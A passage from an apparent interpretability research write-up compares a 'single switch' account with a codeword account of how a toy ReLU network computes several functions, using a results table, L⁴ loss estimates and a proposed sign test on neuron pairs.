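| 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0.16 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and −0.5 | 0.7 and 0.06 |
| −1 | 0.8 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.64 and 0 |

The single switch is exact on the first row but fails badly on the other two. The codewords give small errors on all three rows but keep the two functions distinct.

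The L⁴ network's loss already makes it very unlikely that the layer acts as a single switch. Suppose the layer turned on whenever the active values added up to more than zero, and passed them on at 0.81 of their strength. At p = 0.02, the wrongly passed and wrongly blocked features alone would cause about 40 per cent of the naive solution's L⁴ loss, which is roughly 11 times the trained network's loss. The trained network's neurons must therefore respond to different features largely separately.

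The sign test would show how complete that separation is. An average pair of codewords in the L⁴ network shares about 0.55 neurons, so roughly half of the 4,950 pairs are suitable for the test. The result is harder to predict for the original model, because its sparse input weights could let groups of neurons switch on and off separately. If its outputs followed the single-switch column, the ReLU-shaped curves from 2025 would be a property of one-hot inputs. If they followed the codeword column, the network would be separating some of its functions, even though its low loss came from the mixing term.
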